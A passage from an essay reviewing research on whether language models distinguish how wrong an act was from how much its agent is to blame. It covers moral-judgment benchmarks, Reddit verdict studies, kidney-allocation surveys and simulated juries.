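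The duties part comes closer to asking about blame because it asks whether someone's excuse for not doing something is reasonable. But many of these "excuses" are justifications in Austin's sense. For example, if someone asks you to walk the dog and you refuse because it has just been out, you have done nothing wrong.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, describe two other datasets. Norm Bank is the collection of judgments that researchers used to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. Its situations average 57 characters, so they can include little about anyone's beliefs or excuses. MoralChoice has 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, but nobody has taken either action yet, so there is nobody to blame.

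Moral Stories gives a character one intention and two ways of acting on it, one that follows a social norm and one that breaks it. The anecdotes in Scruples describe real conflicts from Reddit, and the question is who was in the wrong. The table compares these five datasets with four from earlier sections.

| Set | Judgment | What varies within a story | Separate scores for act and agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
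| ETHICS | Depends on the part, such as whether an act is wrong or a claim reasonable | The reason or excuse, in the justice and duties parts | No |
| Scruples (anecdotes) | Who was in the wrong | Nothing | No |
| Norm Bank | Whether an action is good, acceptable or wrong | Nothing systematically | No, acts only |
| MoralChoice | Which of two actions to take | Nothing | No, acts only |
| Moral Stories | Whether an action is moral | The action and its consequence, with the same intention | No, acts only |
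| OffTheRails | Permissibility and intention | Means or side effect, avoidability, action or omission | Partly, but no blame question |
| MoCa | Causation or permissibility | Nothing, since it compares different stories | No |
| SAB-Bench | Responsibility and blame | Roles and circumstances, but never whether harm occurs | No, agents only |
| LJPIV | The criminal charge, or innocence | An element of the offence, a justification or an excuse | No, one final verdict |

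None of the nine benchmarks includes both a question about how wrong an act was and a question about how much blame its agent deserves, so none can be used in its current form to test whether a model distinguishes the two.

OffTheRails would be the easiest benchmark to adapt. A researcher could keep its 400 stories and the permissibility question, then ask about blame in separate conversations. People judge permissibility much as they judge wrongness, so this would be a fair test of whether a model weighs intention differently in the two judgments. It couldn't test for moral luck, because the harm happens in every story. LJPIV could test how a model treats excuses if the researcher added separate questions about unlawfulness and culpability.

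### The verdicts on Reddit

The forum behind Scruples is called "Am I the Asshole". Someone describes a conflict they were part of, and other users reply with one of five labels. The verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one. One label means that the post lacks necessary information. The other four combine a judgment of the narrator with a judgment of the other person:

| | Other person not to blame | Other person to blame |
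|---|---|---|
| **Narrator not to blame** | No assholes here | Not the asshole |
| **Narrator to blame** | You're the asshole | Everyone sucks here |

Commenters use the forum's labels to say who is at fault, and no label records separately whether an act was wrong. Suppose a father who has hardly slept for a week, because his child is ill, shouts at a friend who did nothing to deserve it. Many people would say that he shouldn't have shouted but that they don't blame him. The only label that clears both of them is "No assholes here", which the forum defines as meaning that neither party is to blame, everyone's actions are justified and nobody needs to be held accountable. So a commenter who wants to excuse the father also has to call his shouting justified.

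Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 posts to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2 7B. All seven are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. One post shows how little a label can reveal. The narrator refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety, and the seven models gave four different verdicts. Claude Haiku chose "Not the asshole", which by definition blames the sister, but its explanation called her request reasonable.

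To measure agreement, Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two sets of verdicts disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance, with the same verdicts shuffled among the posts. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The correction for chance matters because 76.4% of the official verdicts were "Not the asshole". GPT-4 agreed with Redditors more than any other model did, with an alpha of 0.34. Judging by that alpha and the published shares of each verdict, it matched the official verdict on roughly three posts in four. A program that always answered "Not the asshole" would have matched about as many, but its alpha would have been slightly below zero.

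The models also disagreed with one another. The alpha was 0.31 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 0.13 between GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. Llama 2 blamed only the narrator in 79.2% of posts. Mistral 7B blamed no one in 39.4%, whereas Redditors blamed no one in about 2%. Randomness explains only part of this disagreement, because most of the models were fairly consistent when asked again. Self-agreement was 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude Haiku, but only 0.37 for Llama 2.

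The seven models matched Redditors' judgments better as a group. When more models cleared the narrator and blamed the other person, a larger share of Redditors had done the same. The same pattern held when more models blamed the narrator.

### The same conflict, told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published by the same two researchers in March 2026, uses 2,939 posts from the same forum, all from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways that kept the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged every version.

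| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (differences between repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |

Adding a sentence about the weather made no more difference than asking the same question again. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other rewrite. This matters when comparing benchmarks with psychology experiments, because Reddit posts are in the first person and most vignettes are in the third.

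However, the question changed along with the narration. The original posts came with the forum's labels, while one prompt for the rewritten first-person posts asked whether the author was "in the wrong". Other prompts asked who was "at fault". The study treats all of these as the same judgment, but "in the wrong" is closer to asking about wrongness, and "at fault" is closer to asking about blame. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because the models correctly distinguished wrongness from blame.

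The stability of a verdict also depended heavily on what it was:

| Original verdict | Share that changed after rewriting |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

The first row matters most here because "no one at fault" is the verdict closest to harm without blame. In the Reddit labels, it covers accidents, misunderstandings and cases like Gina's sadness at the party, which Jesse caused but could not have foreseen. If merely retelling the story changes a model's answer from this verdict to another, a single answer is poor evidence that the model separates harm from blame.

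In one post, the narrator's girlfriend asks for tea with caffeine, which tends to make her anxious, and the narrator questions whether she should have it. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the post's closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator.

It is uncertain exactly how much more often some verdicts change than others. Across all the rewritings, 12.4% of verdicts changed. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts and changed 8.9% of the time, so the other three must have changed about 17% of the time on average. Yet the published figures for those three are all well above 17%, so they can't be averages over the same set of answers. The paper also gives a second figure for "no one at fault", 30.2%, without explaining why it differs from the first. Even at 30.2%, that verdict would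 be over three times as likely to change as "other person at fault".

The pattern also has a less worrying explanation. Posts in which nobody is clearly at fault are often borderline, and the models were less consistent on borderline posts even before any rewriting. When a verdict changed, it mostly became "other person at fault", the most common verdict. A model that moves from "no one at fault" to that verdict still clears the narrator and changes only its judgment of the other person. However, 58% of all changes did reverse whether the narrator was to blame, with shares of 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

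### The same text, asked differently

How the question was asked affected the verdicts more than how the story was told. A further test used 1,200 texts and three question formats. The study varied whether the explanation came before the verdict and whether the instructions were in the system prompt, and it also tried a free-form version in which the model received only the story. The models gave the same verdict under all three formats in only 35.7% of cases.

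The 35.7% apparently includes the free-form version, which explains much of the disagreement. When asked to give a verdict label first, the models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time. This fell to 9.2% in the free-form version because they often gave support and practical advice instead. Another model then sorted these responses into the five categories, but agreed only moderately with human raters. Across the three formats that asked for a label, about 65% of verdicts on 100 unaltered posts stayed the same.

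The sample also makes models look less stable than they would be on ordinary posts. The researchers chose equal numbers of texts for each of the four verdicts, so the two least stable kinds made up half the sample. Still, someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets something like the free-form version, so a benchmark that requires a label may be a poor guide to how often that person will be told they were at fault.

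Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more stable. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. Their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time when their written reasoning included double-checking under every format, compared with 76.2% when it included none. The double-checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since different models tended to double-check the same cases, presumably the hard ones.

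### Anger, remorse and bad smells

Inducing an emotion in a model can also change its judgments. *Sparks of Rationality*, a 2026 study, induced anger either by telling the model in the prompt that it felt angry or by adding a direction representing anger to its hidden states as it wrote. In one story, Dave sells a used car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the buyer later pays $1,000 to repair it. In separate prompts, the model rated how far it agreed that Dave should be blamed and that his punishment should be severe.

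As mentioned earlier, adding the anger direction raised both ratings more reliably when the models reasoned first. The study suggests that a model can use its reasoning to rationalise the emotion. But the difference may simply come from how much of the direction was added in total. The researchers added it at every new word, so a model that reasoned for several paragraphs received much more of it than one that answered in two words.

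The study induced disgust instead of anger when it tested judgments of wrongness. Disgust raised the models' condemnation score, but the score was the average of a wrongness rating and a punishment rating, so it would hide any difference between the two.

Shaw and colleagues put irrelevant passages before moral questions. After reading about something unpleasant, such as a foul smell, Qwen3-4B became over 20 percentage points more likely to call an action in Norm Bank wrong. Letting the model reason first reduced but did not eliminate the effect of such passages in easy MoralChoice scenarios. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect on Norm Bank or Reddit posts.

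Saim and Jiang changed the narrator's feelings, for example by having someone buy a puppy from a breeder "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Positive emotions generally made models rate the act as more acceptable, and negative emotions made them rate it as less acceptable. The average change reached about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale for Qwen-3-8B but was small for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, the newest models tested.

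Remorse was an exception, since it raised the acts' acceptability ratings. A narrator's remorse is evidence about the narrator, but buying the puppy is the same act with or without it, so a model that judged acts separately from agents should have given the same rating. The people in Saim and Jiang's comparison showed no such systematic changes.

### Models as stand-ins for people

If models judged as people do, psychologists could run experiments like Cushman's without human participants. The best-known evidence for this comes from Dillion and colleagues (2023), who compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95 that held across age groups and genders. They concluded that models could help researchers test hypotheses and try out stories before a human study, but acknowledged that a model tends to average away the differences between individuals.

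*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against using models as participants. The researchers reworded 30 of the scenarios slightly, in ways that greatly changed their meaning. Roughly half the original scenarios describe bad acts and half describe good ones. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

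| Who rated | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers trained further on about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. The extra training made little difference here.

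One of the new versions changes a single letter, so that cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" becomes cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. The model's rating barely changed even though the agent's purpose did, and purpose is the kind of detail that judgments of wrongness most depend on. The researchers attribute this to models generalising across sentences with similar wording, even when their meanings differ.

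But some of the new scenarios are very strange. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth and meeting aliens, and people's ratings varied widely around zero. A low correlation on such items may partly reflect people's confusion. The models are also small or old by current standards, and newer ones may well distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". Repeating the test on them would take little effort.

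The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. The critics also consider models useful for brainstorming and pilot testing, and object mainly to treating the models' answers as data about people. Their practical argument applies however good the model is, because if researchers have to check each new simulation against human answers, they still need human participants.

Neither result shows whether models separate wrongness from blame, because both studies used a single rating of how moral the behaviour was. As the invented ratings for Cushman's two questions showed, a model could treat wrongness and blame as the same thing and still produce a very high correlation. The rewording test is more informative about method because it checks whether a rating changes when a morally important fact changes.

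### Assessing the reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose paying less attention to verdicts. They surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for a justification, and none checked whether it was the real basis for the verdict.

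Their main objection to reference answers is that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Averaging a crowd's opinions doesn't make the result true, and different ways of averaging give different answers. They would instead assess whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. To judge the reasons, they suggest dividing moral reasoning into steps and comparing the model with human experts at each step.

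Snoswell and colleagues also object that the model rarely has to work out which details in the stories matter morally, since nearly all of them do. Only three of the 69 studies tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Testing the Path Model of Blame on a language model would require a study like those three.

Looking at a model's reasons would help with the ambiguity of the Reddit labels. A model that chooses "No assholes here" for the exhausted father might explain that he shouldn't have shouted but could hardly help it, or that his friend deserved it. The first explanation excuses him and the second justifies what he did, but both get the same score on a benchmark that looks only at the label.

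But a model's explanation does not prove how it reached its verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that models' explanations changed along with their verdicts, and treats the explanations as rationalisations. To test whether a stated reason affected a verdict, researchers therefore still need to change the facts of the case. If a model's explanation is that Jenny deserves little blame because she didn't know the heat would travel, its blame rating should rise in a version where she did know. If the rating stays the same, her ignorance was probably not what kept it low.

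## When an AI system evaluates conduct

Suppose an employee, Ana, sends a file of 10,000 customers' records outside her company, and the company then asks an AI system to assess her conduct. The same records leak in all four versions below.

| Version | What happened | Finding about the act | Finding about Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | She sells the file to a competitor | Seriously wrong | Fully to blame |
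| Careless | She mistypes an address and skips a check that company rules require | Wrong, because she failed to take care | Partly to blame |
| Coerced | A man threatens to kill her son unless she sends the file | Wrong, unless the threat justified it | Little or no blame |
| Unforeseeable | She follows every rule, but the approved transfer service has a flaw that nobody knew about | Not wrong | No blame |

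Whether Ana's act was wrong depends on what she believed she was doing, what the rules required of her, and whether she had a good enough reason. Other facts affect only how much blame she deserves. If she skipped the check at the end of a double shift because her manager refused to find cover, she still broke the rule, but she deserves less blame and the manager deserves some.

In the coerced version, whether the act was wrong depends on what the file contains. If it contains only newsletter subscriptions, sending it to save a child's life was probably right. If it contains the home addresses of people hiding from violent ex-partners, the threat may excuse the sender but does not justify sending the file.

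Whether a criminal opens the file is a matter of moral luck. It changes what the company owes its customers, but not what Ana knew or did.

An evaluator can make two opposite errors. It can punish a blameless agent. For example, it might treat the size of the leak as a measure of Ana's guilt and recommend her dismissal in the version where the leak was unforeseeable. It can also overlook a wrong act because the agent has an excuse. If a system clears Ana in the coerced version and closes the case, it has judged her correctly, but nobody warns the customers, calls the police or asks why one employee could export the whole file.

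A single severity score encourages both errors. A low score in the coerced version could mean that the leak was minor, or that it was serious but Ana could hardly have refused. Reporting separate findings on how wrong the leak was and how much Ana is to blame avoids this ambiguity. The company can check that the two findings are separate by changing one fact at a time, such as the threat. Reducing one error can also increase the other, as happened with Jeong and Lee's simulated defence lawyer. If an AI agent leaked the file, its logs might show exactly what it did but leave its motive unclear.

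### Responsibility and the kidney

After making both findings, the company still has to decide what happens to Ana. A model may agree with people about someone's responsibility but recommend different consequences. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested this in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, published in August 2026, with cases of patients who need a kidney transplant. The study covered 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran with reasoning both on and off, which made 19 configurations.

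The stories and the human answers come from two surveys reported in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024). In the first survey, two patients are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly. Because of this, Patient A gets the only kidney. Participants rated B's responsibility for three things, from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes).

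| Is Patient B responsible for... | People | All configurations | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the kidney failure? | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models also responded much as people did when B gave up the behaviour after the diagnosis. Ratings of B's responsibility for not getting the kidney fell by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models. Ratings of B's responsibility for the behaviour itself hardly changed in either group.

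The near-perfect match on behaviour depends partly on asking the questions together. Like the human participants, the models answered a series of questions in one session. When Hosseini and colleagues put each question in a separate conversation, the models' average for behaviour dropped to about 4.0.

In the second survey, B has already stopped drinking, taking drugs or smoking, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. Participants decide whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B or choose between them randomly. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2% of the time. Reasoning models chose A 9.4% of the time, and non-reasoning models did so 24.7% of the time. The models picked the random option in 82.6% of their answers.

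Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern. But GPT-5.4-mini still chose B about 20% of the time, which is hard to explain either as holding B responsible or as treating the patients equally.

### What the patients knew

The second survey also varied what both patients knew when they decided whether to drink, take drugs or smoke. They either knew that the behaviour could damage their kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of finding out. The table compares the first and last of these conditions, using ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The human figures are averages over the three behaviours, calculated from Chan and colleagues' results.

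| Statement | Models, patients knew | Models, no access | People, patients knew | People, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 5.95 | 5.93 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 5.39 | 4.98 |
| It is B's own fault that B didn't get the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 | 5.17 | 4.57 |
| Deciding by B's behaviour would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 3.81 | 3.96 |

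When the patients knew the risk, models and people roughly agreed about B's responsibility for the behaviour and the disease, but the models assigned much less fault than people did. Ignorance of the risk lowered the models' ratings of responsibility and fault by two to three points but changed people's ratings by at most 0.6.

People's smaller changes fit the idea of an excuse better than the models' changes do. When B didn't know about the kidney risk, people rated B just as responsible for smoking, which was still B's own choice, but less at fault. The models lowered both ratings by about the same amount (2.5 and 2.4 points), as if "responsible for their own smoking" were also a question about blame. But their fault rating started at 3.82 and couldn't go below 1, so the scale may have hidden a larger drop.

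Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that models resist the word "fault" more than the word "responsible". Their comparison is confounded because the average fault rating includes patients who couldn't have known the risk, while the first survey didn't mention knowledge. For patients who had stopped, the models rated B's responsibility for not getting the kidney 48% of the way up the scale, and they rated the fault of informed patients at 47%. People's ratings were 54% for responsibility and 70% for fault. So people's ratings changed between the two surveys while the models' barely did, although the surveys differed in other ways too.

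The models were also lenient when someone had told the patients that smoking was safe for their kidneys. They treated B almost as leniently as if B had no way of learning of the risk. Whether a person or an AI agent had misled the patients made little difference. This leniency has some support in ethics. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes a common view that patients are responsible for an illness only if they knew the risk and could control the behaviour.

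### Why people made less of ignorance

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that people don't take access to knowledge into account and that the differences between the three groups were not significant. This overstates the original result. Chan and colleagues found that people assigned significantly more fault to patients who knew the risk than to either group that didn't. In their study, people chose Patient A 62% of the time when the patients had no access to the information, compared with 71% when the patients knew the risk.

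Hosseini and colleagues cite Cushman's 2008 paper to support the claim that people often rely on intuition instead of considering what an agent knew. But in Cushman's first experiment, the agent's belief was the largest factor in judgments of both wrongness and blame. The kidney respondents' judgments therefore need a different explanation, and there are several possible ones.

Someone who has never heard that smoking damages the kidneys has almost certainly heard that it damages the lungs, so respondents could reasonably think that B was taking a chance with their own health anyway. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't separate knowledge of the kidney risk from knowledge that the behaviour is unhealthy. In contrast, Jenny either expects the weld to burn her partner or expects no harm at all.

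B's smoking also harms only B. When Jenny goes ahead despite expecting to burn someone else, her belief shows how little she cares about that person. A smoker's knowledge of the risks doesn't show a similar disregard for others, so it may count for less.

The survey's design probably also reduced the effect. Each respondent read about only one level of knowledge and had nothing to compare it with, while Cushman's participants could compare agents who expected harm with agents who didn't. The models saw every level of knowledge in the same session, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. This can't fully explain their sensitivity, because they still reduced responsibility sharply when they answered each question separately. The human respondents weren't simply inattentive either, since Chan and colleagues excluded 75 of the 520 for failing attention checks, one of which asked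 what the patients had known.

### A fairness principle or a failure

According to Hosseini and colleagues, the models choose randomly because they are committed to treating patients equally, not because they fail to connect responsibility with its consequences. On average, the models rated the unfairness of deciding by B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, while people rated it at 3.9. The models' preference for a random choice also held when the wording changed. Five models chose the third option 79% of the time when it was "decide randomly", 74% when it was "flip a coin" and 59% when it was "decline to choose". If they were only avoiding a decision, they should have chosen "decline to choose" at least as often as the other two, though 59% is high enough to suggest that avoidance plays some part.

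Hosseini and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 279 answers, the model rated B as highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave a reason based on fairness. The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program sorted the answers by keywords, and almost any explanation for choosing randomly will mention fairness or equal treatment. The text from the two OpenAI models was an explanation written for the reader, since OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning.

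Better evidence comes from a story about hip replacements, in which smoking doesn't cause the disease but makes infections after surgery more likely. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose randomly every time in the stories about kidneys and lung cancer, but gave the hip operation to the non-smoker 85% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of choosing the non-smoker rose from 33% to 73%. Both seem to have applied a coherent rule that a patient's behaviour matters if it affects how well the treatment will work, but not as a reason to punish the patient. Most of the other models showed no such change, so the average difference between the three stories was not significant.

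Two results count against the idea that the models firmly excluded past behaviour from the decision. When they received the choice on its own, random answers fell from 83% to 64%, and A and B were each chosen more often. The models also chose A 24.2% of the time when the patients knew the risk, but 7.5% when the patients had no access to the information. B's knowledge shouldn't matter if past behaviour doesn't, so a minority of answers did hold B's responsibility against B.

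The effect of reasoning is also less general than the paper suggests. Turning reasoning on raised the average rating of B's responsibility for the disease by 0.36 points and for not getting the kidney by 0.56. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%, which Hosseini and colleagues interpret as a widening gap between judgment and consequence. But two models account for most of the increase in random choices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from choosing A 32.8% of the time to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so they had little room to move further from people.

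On balance, most of the configurations are better described as following a principle than as failing, and many professionals share that principle. *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy*, guidance from the American health agency HRSA, raises ethical concerns about excluding patients for behaviour such as substance use. *Ethics of making patients responsible* separates responsibility for a task from blame. On this view, a doctor can make a patient responsible for giving up smoking without blaming them if they fail. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation* discusses almost exactly the situation in the survey. It reports objections that poverty and early role models influence drinking, and that using responsibility as a tiebreaker could stigmatise patients.

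However, some of the clinicians interviewed for *There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly* thought it could be fair to give patients with harmful habits lower priority when resources were very scarce. Elizabeth Shaw writes in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* that Britain's National Health Service increasingly restricts treatment for some patients because of their unhealthy behaviour.

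The models may have learned their principle from medical ethics, or from training that discourages answers that could look discriminatory. Either way, an evaluator mainly needs to know how widely they apply it. Declining to penalise a smoker is defensible because transplants are meant to treat people, not to punish them. A model would be misapplying the principle if it found that Ana had sold the file but recommended treating her the same as a colleague who had done nothing. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist in a legal setting, where responsibility is supposed to have consequences. They also warn that a clinician who sees a model agree about a patient's responsibility may wrongly expect its recommendation to reflect that judgment.

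### Judging effort by results

Employers decide about credit and bonuses more often than about leaks, and here too a model can give plausible ratings by a different rule from the one people use. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each has a strength $S$ between 1 and 10 and makes an effort $E$ between 0 and 100%. The force that a contestant produces is

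$$F = S \times E,$$

and the pair succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

Suppose a contestant with a strength of 10 makes a 30% effort, while a partner with a strength of 3 makes a 100% effort. Each produces a force of 3, so together they fail to lift a box that weighs 8. Although both produced the same force, people tend to blame the stronger contestant more in cases like this, because that person hardly tried and could have changed the result. The pair would have lifted the box if the stronger contestant had made at least a 50% effort, while the weaker one could not have tried any harder.

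Xiang and colleagues gave 55 such scenarios to 2024 versions of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 and compared the answers with seven possible rules. Force best predicted overall how all three models assigned blame and credit. For people, the best rule combined effort with how easily either contestant could have changed the result. When the question was about bonuses instead, people's answers closely followed effort, with correlations of 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes, while the models' answers again followed force.

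The difference was easy to miss because GPT-4's credit ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's. Contestants who try harder usually also produce more force. The two rules give different ratings only when strength varies, and then the force rule penalises people for being weak. At Ana's company, an evaluator using the force rule would give more blame to a new employee who tries hard but catches few mistakes than to an expert who catches slightly more with little effort. In the terms of the Path Model, such an evaluator considers what people contributed but not what they could have done.

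These three models are out of date, and the scenarios gave strength, effort and force as numbers. A manager's notes usually record results more fully than effort. This could make the problem worse, even for a model that follows the human rule when given all the figures.

### Simulated jurors

Courts are the clearest example of institutions beginning to use language models to judge conduct. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* describes a growing use of chatbots in courts and quotes Newsom, an American judge who suggested in 2024 that judges consider whether language models could inform their interpretation of legal texts. The paper found that some models, like people, considered both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone broke it, and concludes that such judgments are not necessarily worse for coming from a model. This result concerns whether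 someone broke a rule, not whether they are to blame, since a person can clearly break a rule and still have an excuse.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, reports that some lawyers practise trials in front of juries simulated by language models and revise their strategy accordingly. Wu's benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 invented American criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. In one, a woman stabs her partner once during a fight, after he has sent her threatening messages. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds, and each juror chose the most serious charge that the evidence supported, or "not guilty".

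The available charges depend partly on the defendant's state of mind. A simulated juror in the stabbing case chose manslaughter on the grounds that the woman had been reckless but hadn't meant to kill. Murder and manslaughter can involve the same fatal wound, so a juror choosing between them must decide what the defendant intended or foresaw. Most legal benchmarks, including the Chinese and Korean ones described earlier, mainly test whether a charge holds.

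Wu mainly tests whether a speech by the defendant changes the verdict. A lawyer rated each charge for severity from 0 to 15, and Wu compared the verdicts with and without the speech. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts had the same severity either way. With the speech, the average severity rose for 15 of the 20 models, by up to 0.59 points, and fell for the other five, by up to 0.55. When 12 American laypeople judged 25 of the cases, the speeches raised the severity of their verdicts by an average of 0.29 points.

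Some models became more lenient when a defendant expressed remorse, while others treated the remorse as an admission. Remorse may be a good reason for a lighter sentence, but regretting a killing doesn't make it less intentional. A juror who moves from murder to manslaughter because the defendant is sorry has let a judgment about the person change the finding about the act. But a defendant's speech can also contain evidence, such as an account of a threat, and we can't tell from a change of verdict alone which part of the speech caused it.

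The defendant's background had a more consistent effect than emotion or remorse. Simulated jurors tended to respond more favourably to the speech when the defendant's background suited their politics. This would be a serious bias in an actual assessment of conduct, but Wu had told the models "Your role background may affect your decision", so they were partly following instructions.

JuryBench can't show whether the models make either of the two errors in Ana's case. Wu classes duress as a justification alongside self-defence, and gives every acquittal a severity of 0. An acquittal therefore gets the same score whether the juror thinks the defendant did nothing wrong, excuses a wrong act, or finds the evidence too weak. Asking jurors who acquit whether the act itself was lawful would separate some of these cases. The jurors also voted alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case and usually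 have to agree.

### Should an evaluator blame as people do?

A simulated jury should reproduce people's biases, because a lawyer wants to know what actual jurors will do. For a system that recommends whether to discipline Ana, matching people's judgments is useful only if it leads to better or more acceptable decisions.

There is a reasonable case for AI systems to match human judgments of blame. Without an agreed standard for the correct amount of blame, considered human judgment may be the best standard available. People also have to live with the decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest that hospitals could lose public trust if their policies conflict too much with local moral standards, and a company could similarly lose its employees' trust if its system ignored effort or excuses.

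An evaluator that discards human rules can also lose useful information. Xiang and colleagues note that effort shows a willingness to contribute, and that people who try harder are more likely to improve. Even outcomes are useful evidence of carelessness when nobody knows what precautions Ana took.

The case against begins with the fact that a survey can show what people prefer without showing that they are right. Bunnik (2023), in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, reports that the public consistently wants "own fault" to count when hospitals allocate organs. She argues that policymakers shouldn't follow this preference, because addiction is an illness with causes largely beyond the patient's control. She goes further than she needs to when she denies that the preference has any valid ethical basis. Chan and colleagues note, for instance, that giving lower priority to patients who are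 responsible for their illness could be justified if a widely known rule discouraged unhealthy behaviour. But Bunnik's more general point about public preferences holds whatever one thinks about organs.

It is also unclear whose judgments an evaluator should match. The German focus groups in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* were ambivalent about "own fault", and some participants wanted to consider it only as a sign of how well a transplant would work. Judgments also vary with culture and political loyalty, and averaging them could produce a judgment that few people hold.

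Outcome effects are the human reaction that is hardest to justify copying, since they may come partly from hindsight bias and mostly disappear when people compare two cases side by side. A system that blamed Ana more because a criminal found the file would therefore copy a reaction that many people would reject on reflection. It could also do more damage than a single manager with the same bias, because a company that uses one model for every case and every appeal repeats the same mistake, while an employee judged by a manager can appeal to another who makes different mistakes.

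This bias is a mistake about a fact, so an evaluator can correct it without rejecting anyone's values. The company could withhold what happened to the file until the system has assessed Ana's precautions. The system would still weigh intention, effort and excuses, as people do, but it would judge them by what Ana could have known at the time.

People disagree about whether the same carelessness deserves harsher punishment when it causes more harm, and better estimates of risk won't resolve that. The company should therefore decide in advance whether its penalties depend on the resulting harm, rather than leave the choice to whatever a model has learned. If they do, the system can recommend a heavier penalty when a criminal uses the records, but its finding about how careless Ana was should stay the same.
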